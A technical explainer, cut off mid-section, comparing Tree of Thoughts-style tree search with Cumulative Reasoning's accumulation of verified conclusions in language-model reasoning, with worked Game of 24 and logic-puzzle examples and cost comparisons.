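# Accumulating verified conclusions versus tree search in language-model reasoning

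## What does a language model keep between reasoning steps?

A language model often does better on hard problems when it writes out intermediate work before it answers. Tree search and accumulation differ in which of that work the model receives when it writes the next step. In tree search, the model receives one line of partial work at a time, while a controlling program sets the other lines aside or drops them. In accumulation, the program stores every conclusion that passes a check and gives the model all of them. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented the best-known form of tree search, and *Cumulative Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the main example of accumulation.

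### Tokens, context and sampling

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, so a page of 300 words comes to about 400 tokens. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of these:

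p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Each factor depends only on the earlier tokens and the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training has fixed.

The context is all the text the model reads when it writes its next words, including what it has already written in the same response. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the data used in training. In late 2026, the maximum context size for most of Anthropic's current models is a million tokens, though the company warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows.

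The program has to pick a token from the list of probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At T = 1 these stay the same. At T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the program picks the most probable token more often, and as T approaches zero sampling turns into greedy decoding. At ordinary temperatures, two runs from an identical context can diverge after a few words. Accumulating verified conclusions and tree search both need this variety, or some other way of getting different proposals from the same model.

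### One chain, or many chains and a vote

The simplest way to get a model to produce intermediate work is to show it examples that include such work. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked solutions before each new question, and the model wrote its own solution in the same style. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer alone, the model gave 27. With worked examples, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

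Each such piece of text is a thought. It may be an equation, a sentence of an argument, or sometimes a paragraph of a plan. In a chain of thought, the model writes each thought zᵢ with the problem x and all the earlier thoughts z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁ in its context. Wei and colleagues also tested whether the text of the steps matters or only the extra computing time. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed. In another, it gave its reasoning only after the answer. Both did about as well as asking for the answer outright, which suggests that the chain helps because the next step can use the written "3". This also makes a chain fragile, because a mistake such as 23 − 20 = 4 would stay in the context for every later step.

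One remedy is to run the whole chain many times. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains for each question, discarded the reasoning and took the most common final answer, a method called self-consistency. It can succeed even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose 30% of chains reach the right answer and the rest are split among seven wrong ones, at 10% each. Out of 40 chains, the right answer gets 12 votes on average and each wrong one gets 4. But if 40% of the chains make the same mistake, that mistake gets 16 votes on average against 12 for the right answer, and sampling more chains makes it more likely to win. For any single problem, accuracy therefore rises steadily with the number of chains only if the right answer is the model's most frequent one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*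 (2026) describes such a rise in general.

Voting also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. A more important limit here is that the chains share nothing before the vote. If the seventh chain proves something useful but contains a mistake in its last line, the eighth still starts with only the original problem.

### What the program puts back

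Both tree search and accumulation break the work into separate calls to a model. Between calls, the model keeps nothing of the problem. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each generation request as "independent and stateless", and according to Anthropic's guide to its interface, programmers should send the full conversation history with every request. A chat service appears to remember because software resends the earlier messages, or an equivalent stored copy, with each new one. OpenAI charges for the earlier messages again as input tokens even when its servers store the conversation.

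In the apple problem, suppose that one call produces 23 − 20 = 3 and the program then makes a second call with only the original question. The second call does not include the 3. The model's parameters hold general knowledge from training, including how to subtract, but they do not change between calls, so they do not store the result of this subtraction. The model has to work it out again and may get it wrong this time.

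The program is under no obligation to replay events faithfully, either. Anthropic's guide points out that the earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from the model at all. A program can therefore delete a failed attempt, insert a result from a calculator, or set side by side two conclusions that the model reached in unrelated calls. Besta, Memedi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts*, write this down as a cycle. Leaving out some processing of the text on its way in and out, it runs:

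cᵢ = f(pᵢ, c′ᵢ₋₁)
oᵢ = LLM(cᵢ)
c′ᵢ = f′(cᵢ, oᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the new prompt, c′ᵢ₋₁ is what is kept from the previous round, cᵢ is the context the model reads and oᵢ is its output. The functions f and f′ determine what enters the context and what is kept. Besta and colleagues note that interfaces like OpenAI's often leave the user to specify these functions. The model doesn't require a particular choice, and tree search and accumulation differ mainly in the functions they use.

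The state is the problem and the partial work that the model sees at a given step. For tree search, Yao and colleagues write it as s = [x, z₁…ᵢ], where x is the problem and z₁…ᵢ are the thoughts along one path. In accumulation, the state is the problem plus every conclusion accepted so far, whichever approach produced it.

### Trees and directed acyclic graphs

The calculation (17 × 23 + 5) × (17 × 23 − 9) = 151,272 uses the product 17 × 23 in both brackets. It can be drawn as a graph with one node for each operation and an arrow from each result to the operation that uses it. In a tree, each result can feed only one later operation, so 17 × 23 has to be computed twice and the calculation takes five operations. If a result can feed several later operations, 17 × 23 is computed once and used in both brackets, which reduces the total to four.

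The second drawing is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Its connections are arrows ("directed"), and no route along them leads back to its starting point ("acyclic"), so no result depends on itself. Every tree is a DAG, but in a DAG one item can also support several others.

Reusing a result may save only one multiplication, but the savings compound when shared results are built from other shared results. For example, squaring 3 ten times in succession takes ten multiplications with reuse. Without reuse, both factors of every square have to be computed separately, which takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 multiplications. Other fields have long distinguished between computing with and without reuse. *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks* (2014) gives the standard terms for arithmetic, in which a circuit may use a computed quantity many times but a formula may use it only once. *Proofs,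 Circuits, and Communication* (2022) describes the same distinction in logic, where a proof is tree-like if each derived statement serves as a premise at most once, while proofs in general are directed acyclic graphs (DAGs), which allow reuse.

The tree in this example differs from a search tree. Its final multiplication needs both brackets, whereas the branches of a search tree are usually alternative attempts, and one successful path is enough. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two kinds of tree. Work can still be repeated in a search tree. If the model works out 17 × 23 before two attempts branch, both inherit the product. If it works out the product later, on one branch, the result isn't available on the other, and the model has to multiply again.

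A solution can be a DAG even when it is written as a list. Zhang and colleagues give a logic puzzle in which Rock is an animal but not a mammal. All monkeys are mammals, every animal is either a monkey or a bird, birds can fly, and whatever flies has wings. The question is whether Rock has wings. The solution is written as a list: Rock is not a monkey; Rock is a monkey or a bird; so Rock is a bird, can fly and has wings. "Rock is a bird" depends on two separate conclusions, and both of them depend on the fact that Rock is an animal but not a mammal. A model that writes the whole list in one call has every earlier line in its context and can combine any of them. Accumulation lets a model do the same with conclusions from separate calls.

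### Correct is not the same as promising

A program that keeps some thoughts and drops others needs a way to assess them. It can use a verifier, which checks whether a step is correct, or an evaluator, which estimates whether a state is likely to lead to a solution. Either can be a language model with suitable instructions or an ordinary program.

The Game of 24, a puzzle that Yao and colleagues use, shows how much the two approaches can differ. The player has to make 24 from four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, using ordinary arithmetic and each number once.

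- The step 13 − 9 = 4 is correct and leaves 4, 4 and 10. It is also promising, since (10 − 4) × 4 = 24.
- The step 10 − 9 = 1 is just as correct, but it leaves 1, 4 and 13, and no combination of those makes 24. A verifier should accept this step and an evaluator should reject the resulting state.
- The step 13 − 4 = 5 is false. It leaves 5, 9 and 10, which add up to 24, so an evaluator that looks only at the remaining numbers will be delighted with it.

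Tree search relies mainly on an evaluator to decide where to use the next model call. Yao and colleagues say the evaluator's judgements only have to be roughly helpful. Accumulation relies on a verifier, because later steps are supposed to build on stored conclusions without checking them again. A verifier therefore has to meet a much higher standard, and a success rate that is low but useful for spotting good directions would not be good enough.

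The two kinds of judge are easy to mix up in training. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models, which judge whether the current step is correct, from value models, which predict whether the solution will end in the right answer. The paper examines a common way to label steps for process reward models without human help, in which a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step and the step is labelled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. But a model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one, so the label reflects the chance of reaching the right answer from that step, not whether the step is correct. Judges trained on these labels were worse at locating errors than a judge trained on human labels, despite having more than three times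 as many examples.

### Two policies and four differences

Tree search keeps several separate states and uses an evaluator to choose among them. At each step, it gives the model only the path that leads to the current state. Accumulation keeps a single growing store of conclusions and makes the whole store available at every later step. A verifier checks each conclusion before it enters the store.

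The most obvious problem with tree search is repeated work. A conclusion reached on one branch isn't available on the others, so the model may derive it many times. *Reasoning Topology Matters* (2026) estimates the work for a tree as on the order of bᵈ, for b continuations at each of d levels, and the work for a graph as on the order of its nodes plus its connections. With five continuations and three levels, the tree ends in 125 leaves. The comparison slightly favors the graph, because the first formula assumes no pruning (dropping weak states and everything that would have grown from them), while the second uses whatever size the graph reaches.

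Isolating branches limits the spread of errors. A wrong step in a tree can affect only the states that descend from it, and the search can discard the error by backtracking to a state before it. If a wrong conclusion enters a shared store, the model sees it at every later step. How much this matters depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong conclusions.

The policies also differ in context length. If a search has produced 60 thoughts but is at most six steps deep, tree search gives the model the problem and at most six of those thoughts, while accumulation gives it the problem and every thought that passed the check, which could be all 60.

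The fourth is measured accuracy, the share of test problems that each method solves. It should reflect the other three, but only if both methods use the same model on the same problems with a similar amount of computation. Matching computation is hard because several papers measure it in visited states, the number of states a method examined. By that measure, a call with six thoughts in its input counts the same as one with sixty.

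## How does tree search over partial thoughts work?

In tree search, an ordinary program stores the tree and calls a language model to extend it. The program picks a state, prompts the model for possible next thoughts, has it rate each resulting state, and chooses which state to work on next. Sharon (2026) points out in *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* that each request has to contain the whole current path because the model retains nothing between calls.

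### Four design choices

In Yao and colleagues' method, a state s = [x, z₁…ᵢ] consists of the input x and the thoughts generated so far. Whoever applies the method chooses how much text counts as one thought, how the model generates thoughts, how it rates states, and which search algorithm the program runs.

A thought should be small enough that the model can produce several different good ones, and large enough that the model can judge whether each one helps. A single token is usually too small to judge. In the Game of 24 a thought is one equation, in a crossword it is one word, and in a writing task it is a plan for the whole passage.

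The program can generate thoughts by sampling the same prompt several times or by asking the model once for a list of different next steps. Yao and colleagues recommend sampling for long thoughts, such as paragraphs, because the samples rarely repeat. They recommend a list for short thoughts, because the model can see its earlier suggestions and avoid repeating them. Sharon is less confident about lists, since models trained to follow instructions tend to fall back on a few likely ideas.

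Sampling can also produce branches that repeat the same ideas. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026) used Tree of Thoughts to generate eight responses to each of a set of creative prompts. They limited the tree to one level to measure the branching alone. The eight responses fell into about two meaningfully different groups at temperature 0.5 and fewer than three at temperature 1. The number rose to between four and five when a controller gave each branch its own instruction and opening words. The test used creative writing, so it doesn't show how varied the branches would be in mathematics.

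The model can rate states by scoring each one separately or by comparing several and voting. Yao and colleagues used votes in the writing task, where a passage has no obvious score. The model wrote five plans, voted five times, kept the winning plan, and then did the same with five full passages. A vote ranks only the states that the model compared, so, as Sharon points out, the program can't use it to rank states that have different parents.

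### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search advances a group of states one level at a time. Let G(s, k) be the k thoughts the model generates from state s, V(s) the rating of s, b the breadth (the number of states kept at each level) and T the depth.

1. Start with the problem alone: S₀ = {x}.
2. Generate thoughts from every state in the group and append each one to its state: S′ₜ = {[s, z] : s ∈ Sₜ₋₁, z ∈ G(s, k)}.
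3. Rate every state in S′ₜ.
4. Keep the b states with the highest ratings as Sₜ and drop the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to level T, then have the model write an answer from the best state left.

Step 4 reduces the number of states the program has to rate. With eight thoughts per state and three levels, the program would rate 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 states without pruning, and 8 + 40 + 40 = 88 at breadth 5. But it never returns to a state it has dropped, so one bad rating can remove the only route to a solution.

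Depth-first search follows one path until it fails. It uses a threshold v in place of a breadth.

1. Generate thoughts from the current state and sort them, most promising first.
2. Append the next untried thought and rate the new state.
3. If the rating is v or lower, prune the new state and go back to step 2.
4. If the rating is higher, make this the current state. At the final depth, record an answer; otherwise start again from step 1.
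5. When a state has no untried thoughts left, or the program has recorded an answer there, backtrack to its parent and continue from step 2.

Depth-first search stops when it has no paths left to try or has used up its budget. Unlike the breadth-first version, it can return to an earlier step, for example by abandoning a path after ten steps and resuming from the third.

### The puzzle 4, 9, 10, 13

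Yao and colleagues used the breadth-first version for the Game of 24, and *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025) goes through the prompts and code they released. One prompt gives the model an example list of next steps for another puzzle and asks for a similar list for the current one. A second prompt asks whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, and the model ends its reply with "sure", "likely" or "impossible" (Yao and colleagues' paper has "maybe" instead of "likely"). The program asks three times and adds 20 points for each "sure", 1 for each "likely" and 0.001 for each "impossible". Yao and colleagues chose these weights by hand.

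Suppose the model proposes eight first steps for 4, 9, 10 and 13. The ratings below are invented, but the last column is correct.

| Step | Numbers left | Three ratings | Score | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure, sure, sure | 60 | yes |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure, sure, likely | 41 | yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | sure, likely, likely | 22 | yes |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | likely, likely, likely | 3 | no |
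| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | likely, likely, impossible | 2.001 | no |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | yes |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | impossible, impossible, impossible | 0.003 | no |

At breadth 5, the program keeps the first five states. Two of them are dead ends, and one of the three it drops would have worked, since (19 − 13) × 4 = 24. Dropping that state does no harm here because three of the kept states also lead to a solution. At breadth 1, the program would keep only 4, 4, 10, and the search would fail if that top rating were wrong.

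At the second level, the model continues from each of the five states. From 4, 4, 10 it can write 10 − 4 = 6, from 6, 9, 13 it can write 13 − 9 = 4, and from 3, 4, 9 it can write 9 − 3 = 6. All three steps leave 4 and 6. The program treats the results as three different states because their texts differ, so it may fill three of its five places with the same pair of numbers. Sharon lists this as an open problem. Classical search programs save a lot of work by detecting when different sequences of steps lead to the same situation, but nobody has a reliable way to do this for thoughts written in free text. In the Game of 24, a program could detect duplicates by comparing the remaining numbers.

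At the third level the model writes 4 × 6 = 24. One more call gives it the original numbers and the full path, and it writes out (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) = 24. (This puzzle is also a worked example in the released prompts, so it illustrates the method but would make a poor test of it.)

Most of the model calls are for rating states. In the walk-through, the model lists eight first steps, then about six next steps for each state with three numbers and four for each state with two, which makes 8 + 5 × 6 + 5 × 4 = 58 states. At three ratings per state, the program collects 174 ratings but makes only 11 requests for next steps before the final answer.

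### Results on the Game of 24

In 2023, Yao and colleagues tested tree search on 100 fairly hard puzzles using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A single chain of thought solved 4% of the puzzles, while tree search solved 45% at breadth 1 and 74% at breadth 5.

About 60% of the chains made the puzzle unsolvable with their first equation. A chain continues from its first equation without testing it, whereas the tree search compares several first equations before choosing one, even at breadth 1. That comparison accounts for most of the improvement, and keeping five states instead of one adds another 29 points.

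Running many chains helped less. When Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains per puzzle and took the most common answer, they solved 9% of the puzzles. At least one of the 100 chains was right on 49% of the puzzles, so a program that checks the arithmetic could have found a correct answer to those.

The costs of the two methods were not equal:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
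|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 chains | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree search, breadth 5 | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

The tree search generated less text than the chains but cost over 50% more, at 74 cents versus 47. At GPT-4's prices then, 6 cents per thousand generated tokens and 3 cents per thousand input tokens, the generated text accounts for 33 of the 74 cents. The other 41 cents would buy about 14,000 input tokens, which is plausible for a method that repeats the same worked examples in dozens of rating prompts. Yao and colleagues list only 1,400, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. Either way, the number of generated tokens alone is a poor measure of a tree search's cost. The 25-point gap was also not measured at equal cost, since the tree search cost 27 cents more.

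In another experiment, Yao and colleagues varied which model generated thoughts and which rated them. When the weaker GPT-3.5 did both, tree search solved 19% of puzzles. It solved 64% when GPT-4 generated and GPT-3.5 rated, and 31% with the roles swapped. Compared with using GPT-4 for both, a weaker evaluator lowered the success rate in this game by 10 points and a weaker generator lowered it by 43. This fits their claim that ratings only need to be roughly helpful, at least when the search keeps five states at each level and a wrong rating often does no damage.

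### Pruning and backtracking in crosswords

Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for 5 × 5 crosswords with ten clues. The model suggested words for the open clues, and the program tried the most confident suggestion first. After each new word, the model judged whether every remaining clue could still fit the letters in the grid. If it judged any clue impossible, the program pruned that state and tried another. The search ran for at most 100 steps, and the program then submitted the deepest state it had reached.

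They ran the method on 20 crosswords and then switched off parts of it.

| Version | Words correct | Crosswords solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60% | 4 of 20 |
| Full method, best state chosen with the answer key | 67.5% | 7 of 20 |
| Without pruning | 41.5% | 1 of 20 |
| Without backtracking | 20% | 1 of 20 |

Backtracking seems to contribute the most, since the share of correct words falls from 60% to 20% without it. But the version without backtracking, which could still overwrite earlier words, ran for at most 20 steps, so some of the drop may come from its lower step limit.

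The effect of pruning is more mixed. Without it, the share of correct words dropped to 41.5% and the program submitted only one complete solution. But the search had reached the solution in four crosswords and submitted a different grid in three of them. The pruned search could not solve three of the four within its 100 steps. Pruning therefore saved enough effort to help overall, but it also prevented the search from solving some crosswords it could otherwise have solved.

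One cause was a gap in GPT-4's vocabulary. The word "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", was a correct entry in one crossword, but the model treated it as a misspelling of "agenda" and judged the clue impossible. Repeating the question would probably have produced the same mistake. After a false rejection, the search can still try other branches, but they may not contain the solution.

The table also shows that the program sometimes found the solution but submitted something else. This happened in three of the seven crosswords that the full method solved when the answer key was used to choose its final answer. A search therefore also needs a way to recognize a correct solution.

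### Monte Carlo tree search

In breadth-first search, the program decides only once whether to keep or discard a state, using ratings it collects when the state first appears. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go in 2006, keeps revising its estimates as results come in from different branches. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) was an early application of this method to language models, in which the model both suggests the next step and predicts the resulting situation.

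The program repeats four operations until it reaches a limit such as a number of attempts, as *SYMPHONY* (2026) sets out:

1. **Selection:** starting from the problem, move down the existing tree by choosing one child state at each level.
2. **Expansion:** at the bottom, have the model generate new thoughts and add them as child states.
3. **Simulation:** continue from one of them, often all the way to an answer, to see how well it does.
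4. **Backpropagation:** use the result to update the value of every state on the path back to the problem.

The selection rule is usually UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) writes it as

UCT(s) = V(s) + w √(ln N(p) / N(s))

Here V(s) is the estimated value of state s, N(s) and N(p) are the number of times the search has visited s and its parent p, and w sets the weight of exploration. The program chooses the child with the highest total.

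Suppose a parent has had nine visits, seven to child A, whose value is 0.8, and two to child B, whose value is 0.6. With w = 1, A scores 0.8 + √(2.197 / 7) = 1.36 and B scores 0.6 + √(2.197 / 2) = 1.65. The program visits B even though A has the higher value, because B's value is based on only two visits and is less certain. If B does badly again, its value drops and the search goes back to A.

A low score therefore postpones a state without removing it. As the parent collects more visits, the bonus for a rarely visited child grows, and eventually the search tries it again. In the table for 4, 9, 10 and 13, this rule could return to 4, 13, 19 after its three bad ratings, given enough attempts. The extra attempts require more computation. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 attempts as typical for a mathematics or logic problem.

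The search also depends on how the program updates the values of states. *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models* (2025) updates them when a path reaches its end. A program can then record either the average or the best of the results below each state. The survey by Wei and colleagues recommends the best result for code, where one program that passes its tests is enough. It recommends the average for mathematics, because a chain can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and one such success shouldn't make a whole branch look reliable.

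*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* points out that a program searching over text can return to any earlier step by pasting the history up to that point into a new prompt. This is easier than in many planning problems, where a program needs a model of the environment before it can undo a move. The method works for reasoning that consists only of text, but it would not undo an agent's outside actions, such as sending an email.

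### How the method looks from classical search

Search is one of the oldest subjects in artificial intelligence, and Sharon's paper translates Tree of Thoughts into its terms. A classical program often ranks a state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the path so far and h estimates the cost still to come. If h never overestimates that remaining cost, the well-known algorithm A* finds a cheapest solution whenever one exists. The estimate is then called admissible.

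Tree of Thoughts has no comparable guarantee. Its ratings come from a model's judgement and usually express how likely a state is to succeed rather than the remaining cost. Sharon surveyed a range of tree-search systems and found none that computed its estimate from an explicit model of the problem. Several could check a finished answer exactly, by evaluating an expression or running a program, but all relied on learned judgements before that point. Even recent systems that run A* over language-model reasoning use an estimated h, so they lose A*'s guarantee.

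Sharon also found that people's choice of algorithm tends to vary with the length of the solution. Systems tend to rank many partial solutions against each other before going deeper when solutions are short, such as the three equations of the Game of 24. For longer solutions, such as crosswords or programs, they tend to follow a path to its end, using either depth-first search or Monte Carlo tree search. This makes sense if early ratings are less informative when the end is further away, but Sharon does not claim that length causes the choice.

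Some systems avoid separate rating calls. Pendurkar and Sharon (2025) used Levin tree search, which orders states by d(n) / π(n), where d is the depth and π is the probability the model gave the thoughts along the path. The program gets π from the calls that generate the thoughts, so rating a state takes almost no extra computation. This ordering relies on the assumption that paths with higher model probability are also more likely to succeed, which was untrue of GPT-4's first equations in the Game of 24.

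The order of the search also affects how much computation each model call needs, because servers can store and reuse intermediate results for text they have already processed. Reuse is easier in depth-first search, which keeps extending the same text, than in breadth-first or Monte Carlo search, which jump between branches. Newer systems narrow this difference by storing results for the beginnings that prompts share, since all branches begin with the same problem.

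### When tree search pays

According to Wei and colleagues' survey, tree search works best when a program can reliably check the final answer, as with numerical answers or code that comes with tests. On such tasks, they report gains of 10 to 40% over taking the model's most probable output. For open-ended writing, where no such check exists, they find search usually adds little to a strong baseline.

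The original Tree of Thoughts experiments fit this fairly well. In the writing task, human judges preferred the tree-search passage in 41 of 100 pairs, preferred the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the other 38 similarly coherent. Tree search could improve little on a chain of thought that already did well. It raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 grade-school mathematics questions, and from 82% to 83% on questions that need several steps of general knowledge.

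More search can also make results worse. If the evaluator systematically scores some kind of wrong answer too highly, a larger search is more likely to find one. Wei and colleagues call this inverse scaling and list it among the main reasons to avoid tree search, along with easy problems and evaluators that use so much of the compute budget that little remains for exploration. In these cases they suggest generating a few complete answers and either ranking them or taking a vote.

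They also compare the two main families of tree search. Methods like Tree of Thoughts suit tasks where ratings of intermediate steps are reliable or answers are needed quickly. Monte Carlo tree search is more robust when only the final result gives a clear signal or when promising steps turn out to be dead ends, because it uses the results of finished attempts to guide the search.

Comparing such claims across papers is difficult, since authors count different things. Wei and colleagues propose reporting an approximate total for each problem:

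C ≈ 2 P_policy T_policy + 2 P_eval T_eval + C_verify

P is the number of parameters in the model that writes the thoughts ("policy") or rates them ("eval"), T is the number of tokens each one processes, and C_verify is the compute used by any outside check. The formula includes the compute used to rate thoughts, which a count of visited states leaves out.

### What the model cannot see from inside a branch

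The model receives only the current path, so its context doesn't include conclusions from other branches. In the puzzle above, the model works out that 13 − 9 = 4 in the first step of one branch. It needs the same result in the second step of the branch that begins with 10 − 4 = 6, and has to work it out again.

The model also gets no record of why approaches failed on other branches. If the search uses thirty calls to find that an approach leads nowhere, the program may avoid that state in future, but the model can propose the same approach from a neighboring branch. Monte Carlo tree search shares more between branches than the other algorithms do, since a result on one path changes the values of the states above it. In the basic algorithm, these values influence where the program searches next but don't appear in the text that the model reads. Some newer variants described in the survey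 do add written reflections on earlier attempts, which makes the branches less separate.

The program even discards reasoning about the current branch. To rate the numbers 4, 4 and 10, the model may write (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 and then "sure". This solves the puzzle, but the program keeps only the 20 points it assigns to "sure", so a later call to the model has to find the same steps again.

In the released code for the Game of 24, the model receives even less when it proposes the next equation or rates an unfinished state, only the remaining numbers without the equations that produced them. These numbers are enough to continue the game because they alone determine which moves are possible. Without the equations, though, the evaluator misses a false step like 13 − 4 = 5. Only the last calls, which write and check the complete answer, use the original four numbers again.

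## How does a growing graph of verified conclusions work?

Cumulative Reasoning, the main example of accumulation, dates from 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published a journal version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The method builds up a set of propositions (statements that can be true or false) until they are enough to answer the question.

### Proposer, verifier and reporter

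Cumulative Reasoning divides the work among three roles. The proposer suggests a new proposition, the verifier judges whether it is correct, and the reporter decides whether the propositions so far settle the question. Zhang and colleagues used one language model for all three, with different instructions and examples for each. They write that, ideally, the proposer would be trained on similar derivations and the verifier would use a formal system.

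A logic problem consists of premises, which the model should take as true, and a hypothesis, which may be true, false or impossible to determine from the premises. The program runs this loop:

1. Start a store that contains only the premises.
2. Have the proposer write one new proposition that follows from statements in the store.
3. Have the verifier judge whether the proposition really follows.
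4. If the verifier answers "true", add the proposition to the store. Otherwise drop it.
5. Have the reporter judge the hypothesis if the store now settles it.
6. If it doesn't, go back to step 2, unless the program has reached its limit.

The calls don't all read the same text:

| Role | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Statements from the store, the hypothesis | One new proposition |
| Verifier | Statements from the store, the new proposition | True or false |
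| Reporter | Premises, accepted propositions, the hypothesis | A judgement on the hypothesis |

The verifier doesn't see the hypothesis, so it can judge whether a proposition is correct but not whether it is useful. Usefulness is left to the proposer, which is instructed to write a proposition that helps to decide the hypothesis, repeats nothing and brings in no outside knowledge. The verifier also doesn't see the proposer's instructions, so it looks at the proposition with what Zhang and colleagues call "fresh eyes". The reporter doesn't, because the program begins the reporter's answer by listing the accepted propositions as things the model has already deduced, and the model continues from there.

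These prompts don't record failed proposals. A rejection leaves the store unchanged, so the next proposer call could start from the same text. Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 by default. At that setting, a token with twice the probability of the next most likely token becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, so the model would probably make the same proposal again. This may be why their program includes a random choice of premises, which changes the text between calls. The proposer's and verifier's prompts also refer to "two given premises", so a single call may use only a small selection of the store.

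In principle the reporter decides when to stop, but in the logic experiments the program collects a preset number of propositions. It collects two for FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday language, and four for a set of questions about tables. The graphs in those tests are therefore much smaller than the phrase "growing graph" suggests.

### Does Rock have wings?

The puzzle about Rock, which Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate the method, has five premises:

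1. All monkeys are mammals.
2. Every animal is either a monkey or a bird.
3. All birds fly.
4. Whatever can fly has wings.
5. Rock is an animal but not a mammal.

They reach the answer in six steps:

| Step | Conclusion | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| a | Whatever is not a mammal is not a monkey | 1 |
| b | Rock is an animal but not a monkey | a, 5 |
| c | Rock is a monkey or a bird | 2, 5 |
| d | Rock is a bird | b, c |
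| e | Rock can fly | 3, d |
| f | Rock has wings | 4, e |

In Cumulative Reasoning, each row could come from a separate proposer call. Before step d, the store holds the five premises and conclusions a to c, eight statements in all. The proposer writes "Rock is a bird", the verifier accepts it, and the store grows to nine. After step f it holds eleven, and the reporter can answer that Rock has wings.

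Step c is listed after a and b but uses neither, so it could also come before or between them, which gives three possible orders for the same reasoning. Drawing an arrow for each "uses" entry gives eleven arrows among the eleven statements, one more than a tree would have. The extra arrow appears because premise 5 supports both b and c, and both routes lead to d, so the graph is a DAG but not a tree. The logic prompts contain no instruction for the proposer to name the statements it used, so these arrows describe the reasoning and need not exist as data in the program.

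The puzzle can be solved without a DAG. Step b already establishes that Rock is an animal, so b and premise 2 together give "Rock is a bird" directly. Without c, the derivation is a tree of ten statements and nine arrows, with no statement used twice. Tree search could also solve the puzzle, since a single path can hold all six steps. Accumulation would help if the model had reached b in one attempt and c in another, because the program could then include both conclusions in the same call.

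The example also shows how selecting statements at random could slow the work down. Eight statements form 28 pairs, and only two of them, b with c and b with premise 2, yield "Rock is a bird". If the program gave the proposer one random pair per call, it would take 14 calls on average to reach a suitable pair. Showing the proposer the whole store avoids this delay but makes the prompt longer.

### What the store holds in the Game of 24

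Cumulative Reasoning works differently in the Game of 24. The store holds states, each with a list of remaining numbers, and the first state contains the four original numbers. In each round, the program picks a stored state at random and the proposer combines two of its numbers. The verifier uses one prompt to check the arithmetic and another to judge whether the remaining numbers can reach 24, with the same labels as Tree of Thoughts ("sure", "likely" and "impossible"). The second prompt is therefore an evaluator in this report's terms. If the new state passes, the program adds it to the store and keeps the old one.

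The run ends when a state reaches 24, and the reporter then combines the steps into one expression. Otherwise, the run stops after 50 rounds. Zhang and colleagues ran between one and five of these searches in parallel.

The proposer reads only one stored state at a time, so it never combines results from two of them. Each new state has a single parent, so the stored states form a tree. The program adds one state per round and can return to any state it has accepted, whereas the breadth-first search in Tree of Thoughts permanently drops all but the best few states at each level of its tree. Success in this game is therefore stronger evidence for this search method than for sharing conclusions between branches.

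### What can serve as a verifier

The easiest verifier to set up is the same model with a different prompt. It can read ordinary sentences, so nobody has to translate the problem into a formal language, but it can also make the same mistakes as the proposer. Zhang and colleagues print five FOLIO problems with the two propositions GPT-4 generated for each, and two of the ten propositions don't follow from the premises.

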